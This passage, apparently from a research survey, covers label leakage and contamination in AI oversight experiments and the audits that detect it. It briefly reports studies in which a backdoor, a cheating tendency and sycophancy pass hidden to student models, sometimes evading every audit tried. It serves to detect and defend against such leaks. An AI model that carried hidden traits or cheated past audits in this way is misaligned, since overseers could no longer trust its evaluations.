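Behrens and Zdeborová generated random inputs and gave each a random label, so there was no rule to learn. A teacher model memorised all the labels. They then trained a student model on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

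In the largest version, the teacher and student were both GPT-2 models, and the data were 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 labels:

| Share of the teacher's data that the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. With real data, a student that does well on held-out examples may have learned the task. Here it can't have, because one random label gives no information about another. It also can't have learned the labels in pretraining, because the researchers had only just made them up. The information must have come through the teacher. Fresh random examples, which the teacher has not memorised, serve as a negative control because the student can only guess their labels.

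In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear rule with 1,600 weights, which can memorise up to about 3,200 random yes-or-no labels. Suppose it memorises 2,400, and the student is trained on the teacher's exact scores for 1,920 of them. Each score is one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, so the student has enough equations to solve for the weights and get the other 480 labels right. A student trained only on the yes-or-no answers would learn nothing about those 480. In the experiments with this teacher, students trained on 80% of the data reached 99% accuracy on the rest once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 examples.

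This is item-level leakage. It can occur despite the common precaution of keeping test items out of the student's training data, if the student learns from soft labels and its supervisor trained on the test items. The risk in real experiments is harder to judge because Behrens and Zdeborová used artificial data and mostly small models, and in their main experiments the teacher and student had the same architecture. A weak supervisor also has less capacity to memorise than the student it trains.

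### Judges related to the data generator

In many experiments, a language model judges the results, so its preferences take the place of ground-truth labels. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student model's training data. They considered three relationships: the two are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

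In the main experiment, they trained copies of a student on responses to the same 30,000 requests by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. They then compared the copies in pairs, with the models that had written the responses as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

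If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, the other judge gives that student 40%, and the score is 20%. In this symmetrical case, the score is the difference between a student's win rates under the two judges.

For a Mistral student and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini, the scores were:

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
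| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same requests | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, different requests | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the main experiment, the large scores all involved Gemini, although Li and colleagues call the problem widespread. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were −0.1% with a Mistral student and 1.7% with a Qwen student. The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student learned from the generator's choices between responses instead of its written responses.

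The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test with a newer Gemini model, rewriting the text to remove stylistic habits reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the signal is therefore stylistic, and so less hidden than a preference in a list of numbers.

The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it could partly reflect legitimate differences in taste. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included a response from one of its students. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other response. Paraphrasing the responses did not reduce this gap, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3 points.

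A biased judge can greatly inflate a PGR. Suppose fair judges would give the weak supervisor a win rate of 40%, the student 50% and the strong ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.25. If only the student trained on text from the judge's model, and the judge adds 12 points for the familiar style, the student scores 62% and the PGR rises to 0.55. In the symmetrical case, each judge would rate its own student 23.6 points above an even split, about twice the 12 points assumed here.

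### When a trait amounts to a leaked label

Subliminal learning can also transmit a task that the student could not have known before. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transmitted the ability to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network. No pretraining text could contain this function, so the experiment rules out prior knowledge of a rule, as random labels rule out prior knowledge of individual answers. They also transmitted better letter counting, a backdoor and a tendency to cheat in an agent environment, but the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

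The experiments therefore fall into two groups, with the judges on the border:

| Experiment | What the student acquires | Does it transmit target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra outputs on noise images | Ability to classify digits | Yes, at rule level |
| Soft labels for random data | Answers the teacher memorised | Yes, at item level |
| Outputs of a random network | Ability to predict that network | Yes, at rule level |
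| Number lists | A favourite animal | No |
| Logit-linear selection | A language, preference or persona | No |
| Related generator and judge | A style the judge likes | Only if the judge's verdicts are the ground truth |

A trait experiment is relevant to label leakage only if the trait depends on the withheld labels. A habit of writing what human raters like might help a student decide which of two answers is more helpful, whereas a love of owls does not. If Burns and colleagues' generative finetuning used any completions from stronger models, those completions could pass on this habit.

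The student must also be able to learn the signal, which for number lists usually requires sharing a base model with the teacher. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A signal in ordinary language can transfer more widely, as it did with the preference pairs.

The trait must then change the student's answers on the test. A student that learns to write in ways raters like hasn't necessarily learned to recognise the better of two responses by other people. Subliminal learning experiments usually measure what the student says about itself or how it writes, so they don't test this step. Finally, for this to count as a leak, the researchers must claim that the student had no access to this information.

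No experiment has met all these conditions with a real oversight benchmark, so the size of any such leak is unknown. Visible features of the completions, such as length and style, are probably a larger source of label information, because a student can learn them regardless of its base model. The trait experiments show that removing those features may not be enough to prevent a leak.

### Finding a signal that nobody can read

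If a system prompt biased the teacher, an auditor can try to recover it from the data. Hu and colleagues prove that, on average over the teacher's unfiltered answers, no system prompt makes those answers more probable than the one the teacher had. Finding the prompt is then a search for the text that best predicts the data. Their method, SALVE, works as follows:

1. It puts 128 trainable vectors in place of the system prompt and adjusts them until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
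2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
3. It builds up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. An earlier method that also asks the model to put trained vectors into words named it in 17. Seven other prompt-search methods never named it. Several of them found gibberish strings that predicted the numbers better than the default prompt did.

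SALVE also identified the animal when a student trained on the same lists had acquired no preference. A student that doesn't change is therefore poor evidence that its training data are clean. Hu and colleagues got stronger transfer from the same kind of data by training only the part of the student that represents input tokens.

On preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, SALVE recovered a description of the trait in at least one run for almost every student model. On random pairs, it almost always returned generic prompts. SALVE could in principle find a leaked rule such as "prefer poems that mention the sun", but a single prompt is unlikely to reveal thousands of leaked answers. Hu and colleagues tested it only on data built to contain a hidden effect. Some recovered prompts also included invented details, such as an opinion about carbs.

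Hadley and Gultepe tried another check before training. They computed the average change that the data would make to the original model's activations. When they had biased the teacher with a steering vector, this change correlated with that vector.

Madl argues that the right check depends on where in the network the signal travels. In the digit experiment, it travels through the inner layers, and an auditor can measure the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the teacher's overall change. This cosine, which was 0.6 in the two-weight example, predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

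The same check is unreliable for single-word preferences in language models. These preferences depend on similarities between tokens in the output vocabulary, which different models learn whatever their starting weights. Madl removed a company's name from the training targets, and the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, because similar tokens carried the preference. An auditor can detect the preference after training by looking for words that have become unusually probable, and remove it by editing how the model represents the name in its output layer.

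In the hardest case, sycophancy, Madl excluded the words that mark agreement or correction from the training targets, but about 63% of the teacher's effect still reached the student. The effect passed mainly through the inner layers, and none of the four audits that Madl tried detected it. A preference between answers is probably more like sycophancy than like a favourite company, because which answer is better depends on the question. An auditor who looks only for suspicious words could therefore approve a dataset that still encodes the rule behind the labels.

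## Tests that detect label information in a dataset

Most of the label information found in public preference datasets was much easier to see than a hidden trait. One popular dataset contained a benchmark's questions. In another, anyone who could tell which model wrote a response could work out the label. Other teams had trained models on both datasets before the problems became widely known.

### Benchmark questions in UltraFeedback

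UltraFeedback is a public dataset of over 60,000 prompts, with responses from several language models and scores from GPT-4. Developers turn the scores into preference pairs. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the team checked for contamination by searching for 13-word sequences shared with three evaluation sets, then removed the 48 matching samples. The team didn't check most other benchmarks because there were so many, and advised users to run their own searches.

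TruthfulQA was among the benchmarks left out. According to *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024), UltraFeedback contains all 817 TruthfulQA questions, with 3,268 scored responses. Nathan Lambert warned in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a discussion on a public leaderboard's page, that this probably gave an unrealistic boost to Zephyr-7b-beta and to a model that Lambert's institute, AI2, was building. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion for inactivity.

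Argilla, a data-annotation company, had trained its Notus model on UltraFeedback without knowing that the dataset contained TruthfulQA prompts. It added a warning that the TruthfulQA scores of both Notus and Zephyr were likely inaccurate. AI2 and Argilla each published a version of the dataset without those prompts, but models already trained on the original were still affected. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user named YodelJudo asks the developers of another model whether it is affected too.

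The overlap includes GPT-4's scores as well as the questions. The scores show which responses GPT-4 rated highly, so training on them can reveal the answers to particular test questions. Deleting the scores removes only part of this information. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* reports that responses from proprietary models such as ChatGPT tended to score higher, so a student model that detects ChatGPT's style can still partly predict which responses scored well.

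Leakage may have only a small effect on test scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a truthfulness score of 56.6 for a model before preference training and 69.3 after training on more than 60,000 UltraFeedback samples. Training on only 811 TruthfulQA prompts gave 55.7, while training on 2,339 prompts from a different source gave 60.8. The TruthfulQA prompts alone therefore don't seem to produce the gain, although training on so few examples also changes a model less.

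### Labels that follow the source

Each of the Orca preference pairs, published by Intel, contains a response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and one from a weaker model. The weaker model's response is labeled "rejected" solely on the assumption that the GPT response is better. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes how the company asked a newer GPT-4 model to rate both responses in all 12,859 pairs. The model rated the "rejected" response higher in about 2,000 pairs and rated the two equally in about 4,000.

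A classifier that identified the GPT response would therefore score 100% on the original labels, but only about 77% on the new labels, excluding ties. The 77% may overestimate how often the GPT response is better, because the judge belongs to the same model family.

A later version of Argilla's tutorial shows one pair in full. The prompt is a request for the facts in a sentence about a Dutch football ground, in a fixed format. The chosen response is just a list of two facts. The rejected response gives the same two facts, but it starts with a stray space and "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and ends with an explanation. If all of the weaker model's responses start with a space, that character alone would be enough to reveal the label.

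Argilla kept 5,922 pairs after removing ties, low-scoring responses and prompts that resembled GSM8K questions. dvilasuero (2024) reported that a model trained on the cleaned dataset outperformed baselines. That is a good reason to use the cleaned data, but it doesn't show that a response's source no longer predicts its label. GPT responses are still preferred in most of the remaining pairs.

Labels in other public datasets are also doubtful. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five popular preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from the reward model's own mistakes. But when labels partly record which model wrote a response, a method can match them by recognising the model, and researchers will count this as finding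 the better answer.

Human ratings also depend heavily on which model wrote the response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the model's identity and the response's position on the page explained 19.5% of the variation in how people rated AI responses within a conversation. Adding every text feature in the study raised this only to 25.6%. Much of the 19.5% may be legitimate, since better models write better responses.

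### Overlap with RewardBench

RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the reward model should score the chosen one higher. *RewardBench* (2024) mentions that the benchmark may be contaminated, because some of its prompts came from existing benchmarks that developers might have trained on.

Later that year, some of the benchmark's top models turned out to have been trained on prompts that overlapped with the benchmark's own. Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, traced most of the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers produce such a set by giving a model an empty chat template and letting it generate the user's request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model then reproduced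 them, which would mean they entered a training set without anyone copying them there.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe the affected dataset, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, and ran the same search on two others:

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
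| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but it eliminated every match for only 32% of the affected RewardBench prompts. A test prompt still counts as affected if even one match remains, and the team had removed matches only from the Magpie Ultra part of the data.

Models retrained on the cleaned data scored slightly higher. The smaller one rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. Differences this small could be noise between training runs, but they are not evidence that the overlap had inflated the scores. The Magpie pairs shared prompts with RewardBench, but their responses came from Llama and their labels from another reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of these labels reflected different preferences from the ones RewardBench measures. The overlap was contamination,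 but there is little evidence that it leaked any labels.

### Overlap search

An overlap search compares a training set with a test set:

1. The auditor chooses what to compare, such as prompts, responses or both.
2. A program lists every sequence of $n$ consecutive words in the test set.
3. It flags each training example that contains one of these sequences.
4. The auditor reads a sample of the matches and checks whether the training data gives the same answer as the test set.

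Auditors often skip the last step, even though only that step distinguishes a leaked label from a familiar question. Lambert's script, for example, compares only prompts.

A search with a large $n$ can miss short test questions. The TruthfulQA question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" has only nine words, so the 13-word search described in *UltraFeedback* would have missed it even if the team had included TruthfulQA. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several overlaps found with eight-word sequences, including one involving this question and one between the NuminaMath training set and the MATH benchmark. Shorter sequences produce more false alarms. For example, many unrelated prompts begin with the seven words "I want you to act as a".

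A less strict method compares the vocabulary of two texts, giving more weight to rare words. Argilla used it in a tutorial to compare the Orca prompts with GSM8K, and found questions with a speaker's name added at the start. The tutorial describes the GSM8K questions as the test set, but its code loads the training set, so the search did not check for overlap with the test questions.

Overlap search can detect item-level leakage if somebody checks the answers, but not rule-level leakage, because a dataset can show what raters like without sharing a sentence with the test. It also misses paraphrases and needs access to the training data.

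Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, devised a test for a reward model whose developers had not released their data. The test uses 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges. Each prompt includes an instruction to give the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, then rescored the suspect model and four related ones. The four related models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The suspect model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 questions.

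This is good evidence that the model had adapted to the benchmark's format, but weaker evidence that it had seen the answers, since training on other questions in the same format could have the same effect. Wang also calls the contamination possible but not definite.

### Order-based contamination tests

Another test needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text. If the order of the questions in a benchmark file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other order. A model that has memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability, because each question helps it predict the next.

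The auditor joins the questions in their published order, records the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this for $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −30,000, and the best of 999 random orders has −30,020. Then $b$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.001. The model's skill at answering the questions doesn't affect the result, because the questions are the same in every order.

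A positive result shows that the model was trained on the file, or at least a long stretch of it. This is item-level leakage if the file contained the answers. The test misses questions that appeared in the training data in a different order or scattered across the web, and it may miss a file that appeared only once in pretraining. The partial-prompt tests that Wu and colleagues ran on Qwen work better for scattered questions. The order test also fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file runs from easy to hard, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file.

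### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model trained to predict the label from only part of the input, which shouldn't be enough to determine it. The idea became popular through natural language inference, the task of classifying whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, researchers trained models on the second sentence, called the hypothesis, alone. These hypothesis-only models did much better than chance. People who had to write a contradicting sentence often used words such as "not" or "nobody", so the choice of words revealed the label.

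For a preference dataset, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the fields that the task shouldn't need, such as source model, length, position in the pair, row number and timestamp.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from these fields alone.
3. Test it on pairs with prompts that were not in its training data.
4. Compare its accuracy with chance and with that of a model that sees everything.

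Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) thoroughly audited EmoPrefer in *Style over Substance*. In this dataset, people watch a video clip and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. The main version has 1,625 pairs after ties are removed. The scores below are a weighted average similar to accuracy, and guessing scores about 50.

| Information available to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
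| Length of the descriptions | 56.1 |
| Names of the models that wrote them | 65.5 |
| Both of these | 65.8 |
| Full text (trained 7-billion-parameter model) | 66.5 |
| Full text, video and audio (trained 7-billion-parameter model) | 66.8 |

A classifier that never saw a description or a video did about as well as models that saw both. The two videos in each pair came from different models, and win rates across the models ranged from 32% to 79%, so always choosing the video from the model with the higher win rate matched the human label on 66% of pairs.

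A simple word-count classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven models had written a description, so deleting the source column wouldn't help. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that classifiers can recognise many models by their writing, and that for chat models they do better than chance with only the first few tokens. The research agents in the automated weak-to-strong experiment relied on the same property when they grouped programs by author.

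Yang and colleagues also tested models not trained on the labels. One scored 64.3, and when the human label went against the usual winner, it picked the usual winner 64% of the time. A label-free method could therefore get a respectable score on this dataset without any label leakage, by taking the shortcut of favoring the style the raters prefer instead of checking either description against the video.

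Partial-input baselines are good at detecting rule-level information in the fields they cover. They generally miss item-level leakage, because the answer to one pair doesn't help the classifier predict the answer to another. An exception is a field that encodes every answer in the same way, such as an identifier that is an even number whenever the first response wins.

The fields should include formatting as well as metadata. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics section, the final answer appears in a LaTeX box in the chosen responses and after the heading "# Answer" in the rejected ones. A check for the box alone would outperform most reward models. An overlap search wouldn't detect this formatting difference.

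### Success without the question

A model that performs well without some information may still use it when it is available. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models score solutions to mathematics problems when the question is removed. In one test, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked the best. Average accuracy was 64.4% without a reward model, 66.5% with one, and 66.1% with one that was not given the question.

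When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the question, the reward model's scores changed much more than when they removed the question entirely. The model evidently compares the solution with the question when the question is present. Without it, the model can still score a solution on whether its steps fit together, and a written solution often repeats most of the question anyway.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) studied the same issue in multiple-choice tests. Language models often beat chance when they see only the answer choices. To find out whether this affects the models' ranking on the full test, Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 questions in which every pair of choices appears twice. For example, "the sun" and "rain" are the choices for a question about what some aerosols block and for another about what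 increases moisture. The correct answer differs between the two, so a model that ignores the questions can't do better than chance.

Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that shortcuts in the choices don't explain why the top models rank high. The correlation supports that conclusion, but it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that helped every model equally. Because a PGR depends on the actual accuracies, a stable ranking is only weak evidence that shortcuts haven't affected it.

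A post by Alex Turner showed that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also had a pattern that models could exploit, and the benchmark's creators then released a corrected version. The announcement, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports very similar scores on both versions, which suggests that the models had not been using the pattern. One reader replied that a heuristic or two might remain, and cited an experiment with unsupervised labelling.

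Models also tend to learn simple features first. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) shows that the training pairs reward models are most confident about are mostly ones where the longer response was preferred. When a reward model is confidently wrong, it has usually chosen the longer response. This pattern persisted even after the data was balanced for length.

### Label permutation

Permutation tests measure how well a procedure performs when the labels are unrelated to the data. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis and records the accuracy, typically about a thousand times. The formula for $p$ is the same as in the order-based test, except that $b$ is now the number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the run with the original labels.

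Runs with shuffled labels should average about 50% accuracy on balanced pairs. If they average 58%, the analysis is faulty. Perhaps the same pair appears in both the training and the test data, or someone chose the features by their accuracy on the test pairs. A permutation test can therefore reveal item-level leakage inside the audit as well as measure the strength of a real association.

When shuffling labels, the researcher should swap winner and loser together in all pairs that share a prompt, because treating those pairs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Shuffling labels only among pairs with the same two source models tests whether a field predicts the label once the source models are known.

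Shuffling a field instead of the labels shows how much a classifier relies on that field. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names of the source models, their names-only classifier's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3. Their classifier that used both names and lengths changed its decision 45% of the time when they swapped the two names in each pair, and 32% of the time when they swapped the lengths.

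For a label-free method, the researcher can directly apply the answer-key check from Mao and colleagues' theorem. The researcher shuffles the key before the method starts, keeps everything else the same, including the random seeds, and confirms that the predictions don't change.

This check would have exposed ICM's leaky consistency rule on TruthfulQA, because a shuffled key would have produced different groups of answers and different predictions. Checking only accuracy might have missed it, since accuracy against a shuffled key could easily stay near 50%.

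The check can't detect label information that entered the data before the key was shuffled. For example, if raters chose which responses to keep, shuffling the key doesn't change which ones they kept.

### Usable information

Accuracy is a crude measure, because it ignores how confident a classifier is and whether the method could have found the same information elsewhere. Usable information addresses both problems. It measures how much a field $A$ helps a particular family of models $\mathcal{V}$ to predict the label $Y$ when the models already have the permitted inputs $Z$:

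$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid Z)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y \mid Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z, A)$$

The first line is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any model in the family can achieve. The second is how much that surprise falls when the model is also given $A$. Unlike exact mutual information, this measure is large for an answer key, because no model in a realistic family can solve every problem.

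To estimate it, a researcher can do the following:

1. Fine-tune one model to predict the label from the prompt and responses, with a blank in place of the extra field.
2. Fine-tune a second copy in the same way, but with the extra field filled in.
3. For each held-out pair, calculate $-\log_2$ of the probability that each copy gave to the correct label.
4. Subtract the second copy's value from the first's, and average over all pairs.

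Suppose the first copy averages 0.80 bits and the second 0.77, so the field adds 0.03 bits per pair. If the differences between individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with 1,000 pairs is about 0.0095, and the 95% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.049, so the field adds a little information. The estimate can be negative when the second copy overfits the extra field.

The result depends on the model family, since a larger model may already have inferred from the text everything that the source model's name implies. The family should therefore be close to that of the student in the experiment. This test mainly detects rule-level leakage, because the second copy has to learn from some pairs how to use the field on others. Like a partial-input baseline, it will miss leaks that each reveal the answer to only one pair.

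### Control tasks for probes

Some audits examine a model's activations instead of the dataset. A researcher might train a probe on a student model's activations to test whether auxiliary data taught the student which answers are true. A high score doesn't prove that it did, because the probe is also trained on labels and might have learned to predict the answers from those.

A control task measures how well a probe can learn labels that the model does not encode. On TruthfulQA, for example, the researcher gives all the answers to a question the same randomly chosen label, then trains the same kind of probe on some answers and tests it on others. The random labels have nothing to do with truth, so the probe can only predict them by recognising the question and remembering its label.

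A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 72% on the real task and 68% on the control has a selectivity of 4 points, and it could have reached 72% largely through memorization. One that scores 70% and 52% has a selectivity of 18 points, which is much better evidence that the activations represent truth. Researchers can reduce the effect of memorization by using a simpler probe or by keeping all the answers to a question together in either the training data or the test data.

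A control task guards against false positives but doesn't detect leaks by itself. High selectivity shows that the label information is in the activations, but not whether it came from the auxiliary data or from pretraining. Comparing the student with a copy that never saw the auxiliary data would help distinguish the two sources, though it would detect rule-level information more readily than a few memorised answers.

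### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 preference pairs, and the first response wins in exactly half of them. A classifier that sees only metadata predicts the winner in 56% of held-out pairs. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points, so the 95% interval is about 53% to 59%. Chance is well outside this interval, and the metadata almost certainly contains some information about the labels.

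The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If they come from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and the classifier's successes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows to about 2.2 points and the interval widens to 52–60%. The conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

If the classifier had scored 51%, the interval would have been about 48% to 54%. The auditor might be tempted to declare the dataset clean, but the result is also compatible with a leak worth 4 points. Small edges need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 52%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs

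$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

pairs. With only 1,000, the test would miss this edge about three times in four.

Trying many classifiers increases the risk of a false positive. If an auditor tests 20 independent sets of fields on clean data at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict the label. A permutation test can correct for this if the auditor repeats the entire search on each set of shuffled labels and keeps the best score each time.

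The classifier's 56% accuracy is not enough to determine how much a leak could inflate a PGR. If the metadata settles 12% of pairs completely and gives no help with the others, the classifier gets that 12% right and half of the remaining 88%, for a total of 56%. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 66% and the ceiling 80%. If only the student had access to this leak, its accuracy would rise to about 70%, and the PGR would rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

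Alternatively, the metadata might be weakly informative about every pair, predicting the label correctly 56% of the time. A student that is already right 66% of the time would gain little from this signal except on pairs where it was very unsure, so the PGR would barely change. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by checking how the classifier's accuracy varies with its confidence.

### Interpreting the result

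Above-chance accuracy doesn't prove a leak, because the completion is a legitimate input in a preference task and many of its features are related to its quality. If raters value detailed answers, length will predict the label, and a student that prefers longer answers is doing part of what the task requires. The source model can predict the label for a similar reason. A stronger model may win 79% of its comparisons because its answers are better, and a careful reader without the metadata would often choose them too.

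In their audit, Yang and colleagues trained a judge to ignore length and the source models' records, and its score dropped to about chance. They note that this may have removed real differences in quality along with the style. The experiment shows that the judge's success depended on features linked to length and source, but those features may still have been relevant to the emotions in the video.

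To decide whether a field that predicts the label with 56% accuracy is a leak, the auditor has to find out why it predicts the label and whether an overseer without the labels would have it. Response length is not a leak, since anyone can count words. A file that lists winners first is one, because only someone with the labels could have sorted it that way. The source model's name is harder to classify, because an overseer may know it without knowing which model the raters usually preferred.

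A null result covers only the fields and classifiers that the auditor tried. Suppose the first response wins in odd-numbered rows if model A wrote it and in even-numbered rows if model B wrote it, and loses otherwise. If all four combinations of row parity and model are equally common, row parity alone predicts the label with 50% accuracy, and so does the model's name. A logistic regression that adds the two together also gets 50%, but a small decision tree gets 100%.

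Any reasonable set of classifiers can miss more complicated signals, as the number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments show. A student model is also far better at finding patterns than a logistic regression, so it may find information that an audit missed. A useful report of a null result would name the fields, the classifiers and the smallest edge over chance that the test was likely to detect. For 1,000 pairs, that edge is about 4.4 percentage points.

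## Experimental designs that can exclude leakage

Researchers who build their own experiments can block the routes by which labels reach the method, rather than auditing finished data. No single design blocks every route, and each has drawbacks.

### Collecting the ratings last

Researchers can prevent ratings from influencing the training text by writing the prompts, generating the completions, and freezing the file before they ask people for ratings. This is safer than deleting the label column from a dataset that has already been rated, which removes only the most direct source of leakage, because someone may have used the ratings to choose which responses to include.

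Researchers who use this design have to pay for new ratings and can't use most existing preference datasets. Labels can still leak in two ways. The model that wrote the completions may have learned earlier raters' preferences, and the scoring process can reveal the labels, as Wen and colleagues' server did.

Selecting only relevant unlabelled examples can also make them depend on the labels. Semi-supervised experiments usually start from a labelled dataset and discard most of the labels. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, point out that every unlabelled picture therefore belongs to one of the classes the model is learning. This isn't guaranteed when, for example, someone who wants to recognise ten faces adds a large collection of strangers' photographs. When Oliver and colleagues trained models to recognise six kinds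 of animal and mixed in unlabelled pictures of other things, the models sometimes did worse than with no unlabelled pictures at all.

Some precautions matter much less, such as splitting off the test set before rescaling a table's columns. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares kinds of leakage across 2,047 datasets and finds that rescaling before the split has almost no effect, using the difference between two clean runs with different random seeds as a baseline. But this result is for ordinary tables. In CCS, a similar normalization step depended heavily on someone having balanced the answers.

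### Completions from weaker models

Burns and colleagues suggested collecting completions only from weaker models, which prevents a stronger model's abilities from leaking to the student. The student's own base model is also an acceptable source, because an overseer could always sample from it.

Completions from a small chatbot can still leak labels, because the chatbot may have been trained on preference data or on a larger model's outputs. Base models are a better choice, although a recent one has probably been trained on plenty of chatbot output from the web. However, weak completions may be poor training data, so a method that doesn't rely on leakage may gain less from them.

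### Matching the arms

If the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling all train on the same auxiliary data, a leak cancels out of the PGR as long as all three absorb it equally. Larger models probably absorb more. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes on text that included copies of a mathematics test. The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, fell proportionally further in larger models at every number of copies. Using the same auxiliary data therefore removes only part of the error, and researchers should report the three accuracies next to the PGR.

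Each arm of the experiment also needs the same amount of tuning. Oliver and colleagues gave every method 1,000 tuning trials, including the baseline that used no unlabelled data. In an earlier paper, one semi-supervised method had cut the error on an image dataset from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the matched comparison, which used a different network, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The improvement shrank from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9, mostly because the baseline was better.

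A poorly tuned ceiling model also inflates the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.50. If poor tuning lowers the ceiling to 75%, the PGR rises to 0.67.

### Choosing settings without labels

Labels can leak into unsupervised training when researchers use labelled data to choose when to stop training, which layer to read or what learning rate to use. The same problem arose in semi-supervised learning years before label-free oversight. Oliver and colleagues note that researchers who trained on 1,000 labelled pictures of house numbers often tuned their methods on about 7,000 more, although anyone who had those extra labels in practice would train on them.

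Small tuning sets are noisy. To be 95% sure that a measured accuracy is within one point of the true one, a standard bound requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

labelled examples. Many of the methods they compared differed by about a point or less. With a tuning set a tenth of the size of the training set, they could not tell the methods apart.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tests how well few-shot methods perform when researchers choose prompts and other settings using only the few examples those methods are supposed to need. Prompts chosen this way were barely better than random ones, and choosing other settings this way lowered one leading method's performance by 2–10% across eight tasks.

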